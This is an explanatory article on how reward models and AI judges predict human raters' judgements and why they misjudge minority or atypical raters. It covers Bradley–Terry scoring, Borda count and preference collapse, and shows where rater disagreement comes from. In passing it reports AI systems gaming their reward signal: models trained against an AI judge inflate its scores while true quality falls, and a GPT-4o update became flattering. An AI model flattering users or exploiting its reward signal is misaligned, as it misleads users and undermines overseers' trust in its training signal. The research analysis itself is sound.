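# How reward models and AI overseers predict human raters' judgements, and when they misjudge atypical raters

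## What does it mean to predict a rater's judgement?

A reward model is a machine-learning system that scores an answer by how much people would probably like it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, build reward models because having people read every answer a model produces in training would be too slow and expensive. Instead, a limited number of people, known as raters or annotators, judge a sample of answers, and the reward model learns from their judgements to score the rest. An AI judge also assesses answers in place of a human rater, but it is a general language model given written instructions for the task. Both are AI overseers, a term for any AI system whose judgement replaces or supplements a person's when developers train or check another system.

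Reward models and AI judges predict people's judgements, but people disagree. Predictions that are right for most raters can be repeatedly wrong for a few, and a system trained on those predictions will serve those few badly.

### One judgement from start to finish

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collecting people's judgements, fitting a reward model to them, and training a language model to get high scores from the reward model.

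*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. Somebody asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since office-holders change. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. A reward model receives only the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice. The choice doesn't show whether the rater cared about the name or the advice to check it.

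The reward model has to account for many such choices by giving each answer a single score. To build it, developers often take a language model already trained on large amounts of text and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe uses only the output at the end of the answer, after the model has processed the whole text.

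A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance that a rater chooses the Ramaphosa answer. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

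Training starts from the recorded choices and works back to the scores. For each choice, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

$$L = -\log P(\text{chosen answer preferred to rejected answer})$$

With the scores above, a rater who picks the Ramaphosa answer adds a loss of 0.31, and a rater who picks the Zuma answer adds 1.31. Training, which is logistic regression on score differences, adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset. Each choice of the higher-scored answer pushes the two scores slightly further apart, while each choice of the lower-scored answer pushes them closer together, nearly three times as strongly in this example. If many raters judged this one pair and 73% of them picked the Ramaphosa answer, these pushes would cancel out at a score difference of 1.

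The formula does not include the rater's identity. When developers train on all raters' choices together in this way, they produce a pooled reward model. The rater's identity then becomes part of the hidden context, which is everything that affects a judgement but is not given to the model.

The last step trains the second system. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it plainly. The language model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, training maximises

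$$\text{average reward} - \tau \times D_{KL}(\text{new model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

where the second term measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old model's, and τ sets the price of moving.

Developers need the penalty because a system under training will find answers that the reward model overrates. In a controlled test reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), language models trained against an ordinary AI judge earned ever higher scores from it, while their scores from a separate gold-standard judge began to fall. Models trained against judges that reasoned before giving a verdict scored very high with the gold-standard judge too.

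Whose reactions are counted also matters. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update trained partly on a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became more flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

### AI judges, and how far they have spread

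An AI judge does not need to be fitted to raters' choices. Someone writes a prompt containing the answer to be assessed, the criteria and a scale, and the language model returns a verdict, often with reasons. Its predictions of what people like depend on that prompt and on all its earlier training, so its mistakes about a particular kind of rater are harder to trace than a reward model's. With a reward model, one can at least check who supplied the data. However, an AI judge's prompt can describe the person whose judgement it should predict, while a pooled reward model has no input reserved for that description.

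Papers on text generation now use AI judges more often than human evaluation. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 such papers from four research conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers used an AI judge before 2023; 46% did in 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period studied, which began in 2020. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared the AI judge's verdicts with human ones, so many researchers are assuming, without checking, that the judge predicts human judgements. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, attribute the popularity of AI judges to their low cost, flexibility and strong agreement with human judgements, and warn that they make it easy to run an evaluation without saying whom it is for.

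Medical researchers also use AI judges more for evaluation than for training. Among the studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 37 (75.5%) used AI judges only to assess outputs, and three (6.1%) used the judges' scores as a reward in training.

The evidence on how general-purpose models are trained comes from developers' technical reports, which describe methods but don't give the share of training that uses each one. The 2026 reports show that developers use both kinds of overseer, as well as a hybrid called the generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out an evaluation instead of giving only a score.

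- *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of fixed rules, trained reward models that output a score, and generative reward models. The scoring models give steadier signals and train efficiently, but a system under training can exploit them more easily. Generative ones resist exploitation better and vary more from one verdict to the next.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping the conventional scoring model altogether. For tasks without a checkable answer, the language model itself acts as the generative reward model, guided by written rubrics and a small set of human annotations.
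- *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) has a generative reward model compare each answer with a fixed reference answer, and converts the result into a Bradley–Terry win rate that serves as the reward.

So not every reward model now has the conventional design, though other designs can still use the Bradley–Terry formula. Each score may also depend on fewer human judgements than the phrase "human feedback" suggests. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* notes that even for conventional reward models, the preference labels may come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

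### Who counts as atypical

An atypical rater is one whose views, circumstances or habits of judging differ from those of most raters in the data, who may not resemble the public. Casper and colleagues collected what two companies had disclosed about their raters in 2022. OpenAI had selected people partly for agreement with its researchers' judgements. Roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34, so a retired Canadian would have been unusual in that pool.

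Some raters are atypical because they hold a minority view. A language model might give two answers when asked whether eating meat is wrong, one that sets out several positions and one that argues it is plainly wrong. If most raters prefer the first, a rater who is convinced that eating meat is wrong may well prefer the second. She understands the task and both answers but disagrees with the majority about eating meat.

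Other raters share the majority's opinions but judge answers differently because their circumstances differ. If one answer about a broken washing machine recommends buying a new one and another recommends a repair with a second-hand part, a rater on a low income may choose the repair while agreeing with everyone else about what makes advice good. A blind rater who uses a screen reader may reject an answer because it is formatted as a wide table, and a speaker of a regional dialect may find a phrase warm that others find rude. Expertise can also lead raters to different judgements. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research on data from marginalised communities in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with annotators who were not.

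Raters also have habits of judging that show up whatever the item is about. A rater who answers "neutral" to most questions may have no unusual opinions. *SHOE* (2026) had annotators score similarity from 0 to 4. Two kept mostly to the middle of the scale, one gave 0 more often than the others did, and another gave mostly 4s. Such habits can also differ between populations. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), Japanese participants gave the lowest or highest score on a five-point scale in 26% of their ratings, compared with 48% for Argentine and Italian participants. A system that took those ratings at face value would predict that the Japanese participants felt less strongly about the music, which may or may not be true.

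Some raters also habitually decline to judge. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and argues for recording "no emotion", "unclear" and missing answers separately. The Bradley–Terry formula above has no outcome for "neither", so whoever prepares comparison data must either drop "neither" responses or extend the model.

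These cases call for different information. A system needs to know the opinions of the rater who objects to meat, and facts about the life of the washing-machine owner. The rater who habitually answers "neutral" is easier to predict, since a few dozen of that person's earlier ratings might reveal the pattern without the system knowing who the person is. One rater can be atypical in several of these ways at once.

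### Four things a system might be predicting

"Predicting human judgement" can mean predicting any of four things. The first is the consensus label, the judgement that most raters of an item gave, or the most common one if none has a majority. The second is the average rating of a group, such as all raters or all raters over sixty. The third is the full spread of a group's ratings, meaning the share of people who would give each rating. The fourth, and most demanding, is the judgement of one particular person.

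In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe a competition they ran that set the last two as separate tasks. Two items from their datasets show how much the targets can differ. In one, Steve says "hi!", someone replies "hi", and four annotators rate the reply's sarcasm from 1 (none) to 6 (complete). In the other, four annotators rate from −5 to 5 whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" mean the same.

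| Target | Reply to Steve (ratings 1, 3, 1, 2) | Alien questions (ratings −1, −3, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus label | 1 | none |
| Average | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Full spread | half gave 1, a quarter 2, a quarter 3 | a quarter each gave −3, −1, 4 and 5 |
| One person (the second annotator) | 3 | −3 |

The average of 1.25 for the two alien questions suggests mild agreement that they mean the same thing, but no annotator held that opinion. Two thought the questions meant the same thing and two thought they did not.

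A system that does well on one target can do badly on another. Leonardelli and colleagues score predictions for individuals on such scales by the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, as a percentage of the scale's range. The four annotators of the reply to Steve gave ratings of 1, 3, 1 and 2. A system that predicts 1 for all of them has an error of 15%. A system that predicts 3, 1, 2 and 1 gets the spread of ratings exactly right, but its error for individuals is 30%.

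An ordinary accuracy figure can hide the same gap. In a simple example, ten raters each judge 100 pairs of answers, making 1,000 judgements in all. On every pair, the same eight raters choose one answer and the remaining two choose the other. A system that always predicts the majority's choice is right about 800 judgements, or 80%, and scores 100% against consensus labels. It is right about every judgement the eight make and wrong about every judgement the two make, so a coin toss would predict those two better. A pooled reward model with ample data has the same problem. It learns a score difference of about 1.39 for each pair, which corresponds to an 80% chance that a rater chooses the majority's answer, so it always ranks that answer higher. The 80% exactly matches the split among the raters, but it doesn't show which two raters disagree with the majority.

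If the dissenters instead change from pair to pair, so that each of the ten raters is outvoted on 20 pairs, the system still gets 800 judgements right, but its accuracy is 80% for every rater. Only a breakdown by rater would show the difference between the two pools. In the first pool, a per-rater reward model, whose scores depend on who is judging, could get all 1,000 judgements right after learning one fact about each person. In the second, knowing who is judging helps only if each person's 20 dissents follow some pattern.

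## What does a reward model learn from raters who disagree?

When raters compare only two answers, a pooled reward model gives the higher score to the one that most of them choose. With three or more answers, its ranking can contradict the majority's preference, and it can also place another answer above the one that would benefit raters most overall. This happens because training must combine the raters' judgements into one score per answer, and the data doesn't record what caused those judgements.

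### Where hidden context comes from

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe four sources of hidden context:

- The rater may know something that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the day of the week.
- Developers may have merged judgements that raters made by different criteria.
- Raters may want different things, while the data doesn't record who judged.
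- People choose inconsistently or irrationally.

In their formal model, an answer's value depends on the answer and the hidden context, and a rater always picks the answer with the higher value. Random mistakes also count as hidden context. If a tired rater picks the worse answer by accident, the data looks the same as if another rater had preferred that answer, so training treats mistakes and real disagreement the same way.

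Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of merging criteria on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters compared some chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They then used each model to score 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. The helpfulness model gave the harmful answer the higher score in 52.4% of pairs, and the harmlessness model did so in 3.7%. The combined model did so in 25.1%, although half its training data came from harmlessness comparisons.

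They first had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that the criterion would be hidden context, meaning that a reward model couldn't infer it from the input. In the original dataset, raters mostly judged responses to dangerous requests on harmlessness and responses to ordinary ones on helpfulness, so a reward model could work out the criterion from the prompt.

### The Borda count theorem

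Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is the average chance that a rater prefers the answer to another one in the set:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{b} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Here n is the number of answers, and an answer's comparison with itself counts as 1/2. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century. In his rule, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower.

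The proof starts from the pushes that training gives to each score. With many pairs of answers, one score has to serve for every comparison in which an answer appears. The pushes on it then cancel out when the predictions are right on average, even if they are wrong for each pair:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{b} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}} = BC(a)$$

The left side is the same function for every answer and rises with r(a), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Zermelo assumed that the results followed the Bradley–Terry formula, but the theorem holds even when raters' choices don't follow it.

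It does need three other assumptions. There must be unlimited data, so that the share of raters preferring each answer is known exactly. Every pair of answers must be equally likely to be compared. And training must be able to give each answer any score, regardless of the other answers' scores. Real reward models don't meet this last condition, because the same parameters produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when scores are weighted sums of fixed features, an answer that every rater prefers to another can still get the lower score.

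The theorem therefore describes the ideal case. In a simulation with one hidden variable, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores closely followed Borda count and differed from the answers' average values.

### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. But low-income students need that information to work out how to pay for college.

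Suppose that 80% of the students have high incomes, and that the chatbot can offer essay tips, application deadlines or information about the grant. The values in this table are invented to illustrate the theorem.

| Answer | Value to high-income students (80%) | Value to low-income students (20%) | Expected value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Deadlines | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
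| Pell Grant information | 0.4 | 10 | 2.32 | 0.30 |

The grant's expected value, averaged over all students, is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.32, by far the highest. But only 20% of students prefer the grant to essay tips, and the same 20% prefer it to deadlines, so its Borda count is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.30, the lowest. All students prefer essay tips to deadlines, and 80% prefer them to the grant, so the Borda count for essay tips is (1 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.77.

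Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these choices gives scores of about 2.6 for essay tips, 0.7 for deadlines and 0 for the grant. The model then predicts that 93% of students would choose essay tips over the grant, but only 80% would. It also predicts that 87% would choose essay tips over deadlines, but all of them would. The errors cancel out because the predicted and actual figures both average 90%. So even with unlimited data, a pooled reward model can understate how many raters disagree with the majority about a particular pair.

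Borda count doesn't always follow the majority, as another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. Of the raters, 60% value answer A at 10 and the other 40% value it at 0. Answer B is valued at 3 by 90% of raters and at 1 by the remaining 10%, all of whom value A at 0. Every rater values answer C at 2. A has the highest expected value (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C), and 60% of raters prefer it to each alternative. Yet B has the highest Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57 for A, because 90% of raters prefer B to C.

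The result also depends on which other answers are in the set. If someone adds two paraphrases of B that raters like exactly as much as the original, A moves back into first place, with 0.58 against 0.56, even though no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger for language models, which easily produce many versions of one answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, though someone still has to decide what counts as close.

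Developers often replace raters' separate choices on a pair with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many others each one beats by a majority. That would put A first in the second example, but it would still put the Pell Grant last.

### How comparisons lose intensity

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and expected value rank answers in the same order if hidden context shifts each answer's value by a random amount, where the shifts are independent and follow the same distribution, with a mild condition on its shape. Raters whose errors are similar in size for every answer and unrelated to each other would fit this case. The students don't, because income changes the value of the grant by 9.6 and doesn't affect the value of the other two answers.

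A choice between two answers shows which one a rater prefers but not by how much. If the low-income students valued the grant at 0.7 instead of 10, its expected value would drop to 0.46, below that of the other two answers. But every student would make the same choices, so training would produce the same reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of expected values from such comparisons alone, however many it has. They also show that Borda count averages an answer's percentile in each rater's own ranking. A low-income student who ranks the grant first therefore raises its Borda count by the same amount whether they value it 9.4 or 0.1 more than the next-best answer.

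All this assumes that raters always choose the answer they value more, even when they hardly care. Suppose instead that each student chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference in value between two answers determines the probability of choosing each. High-income students would then pick the grant over essay tips 45% of the time, because they value the tips only 0.2 more. Low-income students would pick the grant almost every time. Overall, the grant would win 56% of its comparisons with essay tips and 58% of those with deadlines, and rank first. Whether a pooled reward model fails the low-income students therefore depends partly on how raters choose between answers they value almost equally.

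However, hesitation reveals only part of the intensity of raters' preferences. Halpern and colleagues show that two groups of raters can make the same choices at the same rates and still differ in the average value they place on the answers. When values run from 0 to 1, they show that the worst-case ratio of the best answer's average value to the Borda winner's is at least about η and at most a constant times η², where η measures how sharply raters' choices respond to differences in value. No rule that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. Intensity is therefore harder to recover when raters choose very decisively. Asking each rater for a second comparison can help, as can recording how long the choice took.

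### Why raters might misreport

Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward insincere votes, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters of AI answers have the same incentive to misreport their preferences. In the example with answers A, B and C, the reward model ranks B first when all raters answer honestly. If a third of the raters who love A, or 20% of all raters, falsely say that they prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls from 0.60 to 0.53. A's count stays at 0.57, so the reward model ranks A first.

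The low-income students can't gain by lying about their preferences. They already choose the grant in every comparison that includes it, and lying about the other two answers would only move credit between essay tips and deadlines.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences to methods designed for raters who disagree. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved this for two such methods in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad for the group by claiming to care strongly about a feature of the answers that nobody, including that rater, cares about.

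Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a method under which no rater can ever gain by lying may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average value, where k is the number of raters. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a voting rule immune to lying must either always follow one fixed voter's preferences or always choose between the same two options. As a compromise, they propose taking the median of the raters' estimated preferences, which, under further assumptions, leaves raters little to gain from lying.

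These are worst cases. A paid rater who doesn't know how others vote and may never use the finished system has little reason to lie. Customers rating a chatbot they use themselves, as in the admissions example, have more reason to.

### How training can enlarge the majority's advantage

Even if the reward model scores one answer lower than another, a language model could still give each answer about as often as raters prefer it. Whether it does depends on the last step of training, especially on τ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

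Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model has learned this share exactly. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive how often the language model will give each answer if training reaches its optimum. In the notation used here, with π₀ for the starting model and π for the trained one, their result is

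$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Slocum and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for τ, so training exaggerates the majority's lead by raising the ratio between majority and minority to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the trained model would give A if the starting model gave both answers equally often.

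| Raters who prefer A | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) named the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse". They note that with no penalty for drift, a 51% majority is enough for the model to give A every time. In the admissions example, the gap of 2.6 between essay tips and the grant would become odds of about 200 billion to one at τ = 0.1. The chatbot would practically never mention the grant unless the starting model had favoured it enormously.

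Xiao and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the starting model. Even at τ = 1, if 80% of raters prefer A but the starting model gives B 99 times as often, the trained model will give A only about 4% of the time, so it collapses towards the minority's choice. In their comparison of random pairs of answers from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model often favoured one answer almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Differences in length may explain this, since each added word makes a text less probable. Replacing the usual penalty with one designed to preserve the reward model's proportions cut the mismatch by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

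The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and developers who stop earlier get a milder version of the same bias. Not all of the bias is harmful. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error. Where that is the cause, favouring the majority removes mistakes, as taking a vote would. They also propose a method that controls the variety of answers separately from the drift. In theory, one setting represents raters in exact proportion to their numbers. In their experiments, a setting between that and ordinary training worked best, because the quality of answers fell when variety went too high.

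### The case for Borda count

One can accept the theorem and see nothing wrong with its result. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as a rule that favours consensus, ranking answers that most people find acceptable above answers that some love and others reject. In the example with A, B and C, answer B is worth something to everyone, while A is worth nothing to 40% of raters. A developer whose chatbot must give everyone the same answer could reasonably choose B. Critics of the rule reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

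Maximising expected value requires a scale on which one person's 10 means the same as another's. It also allows a few people with extreme preferences to outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Other rules differ on the grant too. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values together, ranks it first. A rule that maximises the value to whichever group gains least ranks essay tips first, since the grant is worth only 0.4 to high-income students.

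Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that every way of combining different preferences involves a value choice. The argument draws on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions together. Gârbacea uses the theorem only as motivation, because it concerns rankings of separate options, whereas reward models learn continuous scores.

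Gârbacea proposes not combining raters' preferences where possible. If 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a single reward model will serve the 40% badly, and someone who is also in the minority on formality and level of detail will be badly served on all three. The admissions chatbot could ask about family income, then tell low-income students about the grant and give everyone else essay tips, without anyone having to decide whose preferences count for more.

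## When is an unusual rating a preference and when is it an error?

Modelling each rater's preferences separately makes sense only if the rater's unusual choices express preferences. If a rater misread the question and so picked an answer that most others rejected, a system that learned from that choice would serve that rater worse. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. But even a systematic deviation may be an error, since a rater who reads a rating scale backwards will do so every time.

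### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied individual ratings from two datasets whose creators had previously released only combined ratings. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and marked a slight preference, a significant preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The difference between a rater's two scores shows which answer they preferred and how strongly.

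Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different answers, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. After reading 100 disputed pairs from each dataset, they listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

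| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The prompt allows different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
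| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or nonsense in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements come from individual preferences, and that factors such as length, technical level and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of them. In the version presented at a 2025 conference, they attribute "the majority" to such factors. In one example, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53.

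This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers instead of asking the raters. One of two answers is nearly always longer, so length can seem to explain a disagreement even when a rater clicked the wrong button. The "errors" class covers mistakes in the answers, which some raters notice and others miss, but no class covers raters' random carelessness. The study therefore shows that raters usually had a sensible reason available for disagreeing, but not how often they disagreed for that reason.

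### How AI overseers treat disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on these ratings and recorded the probability that each model gave to its favoured answer in new pairs. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the majority's choices in MultiPref gave its favoured answer an average probability of 79% when no rater had rejected the majority's choice, 80% on disputed pairs, and 82% when raters had significantly preferred opposite answers. On HelpSteer2, the corresponding figures were 75%, 72% and 73%.

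Training on every rater's choice, instead of the majority's, made the reward models less confident about all kinds of pairs. But their average confidence was nearly the same for disputed pairs as for agreed ones (66% and 67% on MultiPref, 68% and 72% on HelpSteer2). To do better on new pairs, a reward model would have to predict disagreement from the text alone. When given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, the Bradley–Terry models assigned the smaller score difference to the disputed pair only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The distributional reward models that Zhang and colleagues proposed, which output a spread of possible scores, identified the disputed pair 58% to 65% of the time.

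An AI judge with a widely used prompt was similarly decisive. On MultiPref, it declared a winner in 74% of the pairs that raters disagreed about and 73% of those they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, it did so less often when raters disagreed (57% against 65%). When raters disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, so its verdict would usually go against raters who wanted a refusal.

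### Ratings made up on the spot

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should find out whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. The paper draws on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate".

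Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of feedback on many language models, for people who had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

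The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, where the rater had no real preference but answered anyway. They attributed 14 to preferences constructed on the spot and four to problems such as misreading. Only one seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled opinion.

These figures don't show how common made-up ratings are, because the researchers examined only inconsistent ones. The classification depends heavily on their own view of the content. They counted every inconsistent rating of a greeting or pleasantry as a non-attitude because they couldn't imagine a preference about it. But PRISM's raters were judging answers within conversations, and one who scored a "You're welcome!" message at both 100 and 50 may have been reacting to the advice that came before it.

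A different test used the *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harm of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. A person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels.

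Most ratings stayed similar when the wording changed, but a substantial minority did not. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters may have seen differences that the researcher didn't. The first reactor prompt had an average rating of 80 and the second 65, which suggests that many people reacted to the wording in the same way.

Li and colleagues treat disagreement in the same dataset as evidence of different perspectives. They found that male, liberal and more educated raters tended to see less harm, and people with more experience of online toxicity more. Purely random ratings wouldn't follow such patterns. However, demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, so individual preferences and error could both account for much of the rest.

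### When several answers are acceptable

A careful rater may also choose differently on different days because both answers are good enough. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. "1957" refers to the independence of the Federation of Malaya, and "1963" to the formation of Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A rater who accepts both answers but must choose one will make the other look worse.

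Chua and colleagues let 20 Malaysian participants accept as many answers as they liked. Three participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. Keeping only the most accepted answer to each of these prompts would discard others that most participants also accepted.

But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and such a high rate would produce this result by chance. If each participant had accepted each answer at random with 65% probability, an answer would have had a 72% chance of being accepted by at least two of the three participants. About 80% of prompts would then have had two or more such answers, which is almost exactly what Chua and colleagues found.

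The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had considered the answers. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted an answer that gave practical advice. Two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations, and one reason given was that its options were realistic.

### Asking the same rater twice

Asking a rater to judge the same pair again can help separate preferences from errors. Suppose a rater shares the majority's view but makes a random error 10% of the time. If that rater chooses the minority's answer once, the chance of choosing it again on the repeat is still only 10%. A rater who prefers the minority's answer and makes errors at the same rate will choose it again 90% of the time.

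The table applies these rates to 1,000 raters who judge the same pair twice, of whom 100 prefer the minority's answer.

| | Prefer the majority's answer (900) | Prefer the minority's answer (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the minority's answer the first time | 90 | 90 |
| Choose it both times | 9 | 81 |

After one judgement, a choice of the minority's answer is equally likely to be an error or a preference. After two such choices, the probability that it reflects a preference rises to 90%. With m for the share of raters who hold the minority preference and e for the error rate, the general formula is

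$$P(\text{preference} \mid \text{minority answer chosen twice}) = \frac{m(1-e)^2}{m(1-e)^2 + (1-m)e^2}$$

If only 2% of raters hold the preference, the same two choices give a 62% probability that the rater holds it, and a third such choice raises this to 94%. The rarer the preference, the more repeats are needed to be confident that a rater's choices reflect it and are not errors.

The calculation also assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. If the rater instead guesses on a confusing fifth of the pairs and makes no errors on the rest, the overall error rate is still 10%, but half the errors recur. A rater who finds two answers equally good will also repeat a choice about half the time, so a middling rate of repetition can mean either confusion or indifference.

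Repeating a comparison exactly does not catch errors that a rater makes every time. Someone who always picks the answer on the left will do so again, but swapping the answers would reveal the habit. Rewording the prompt can similarly reveal choices that depend on phrasing. Neither change helps if one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, because both may answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore call consistency necessary but not sufficient for a valid rating, and they recommend interviewing some raters about how they understand the criteria.

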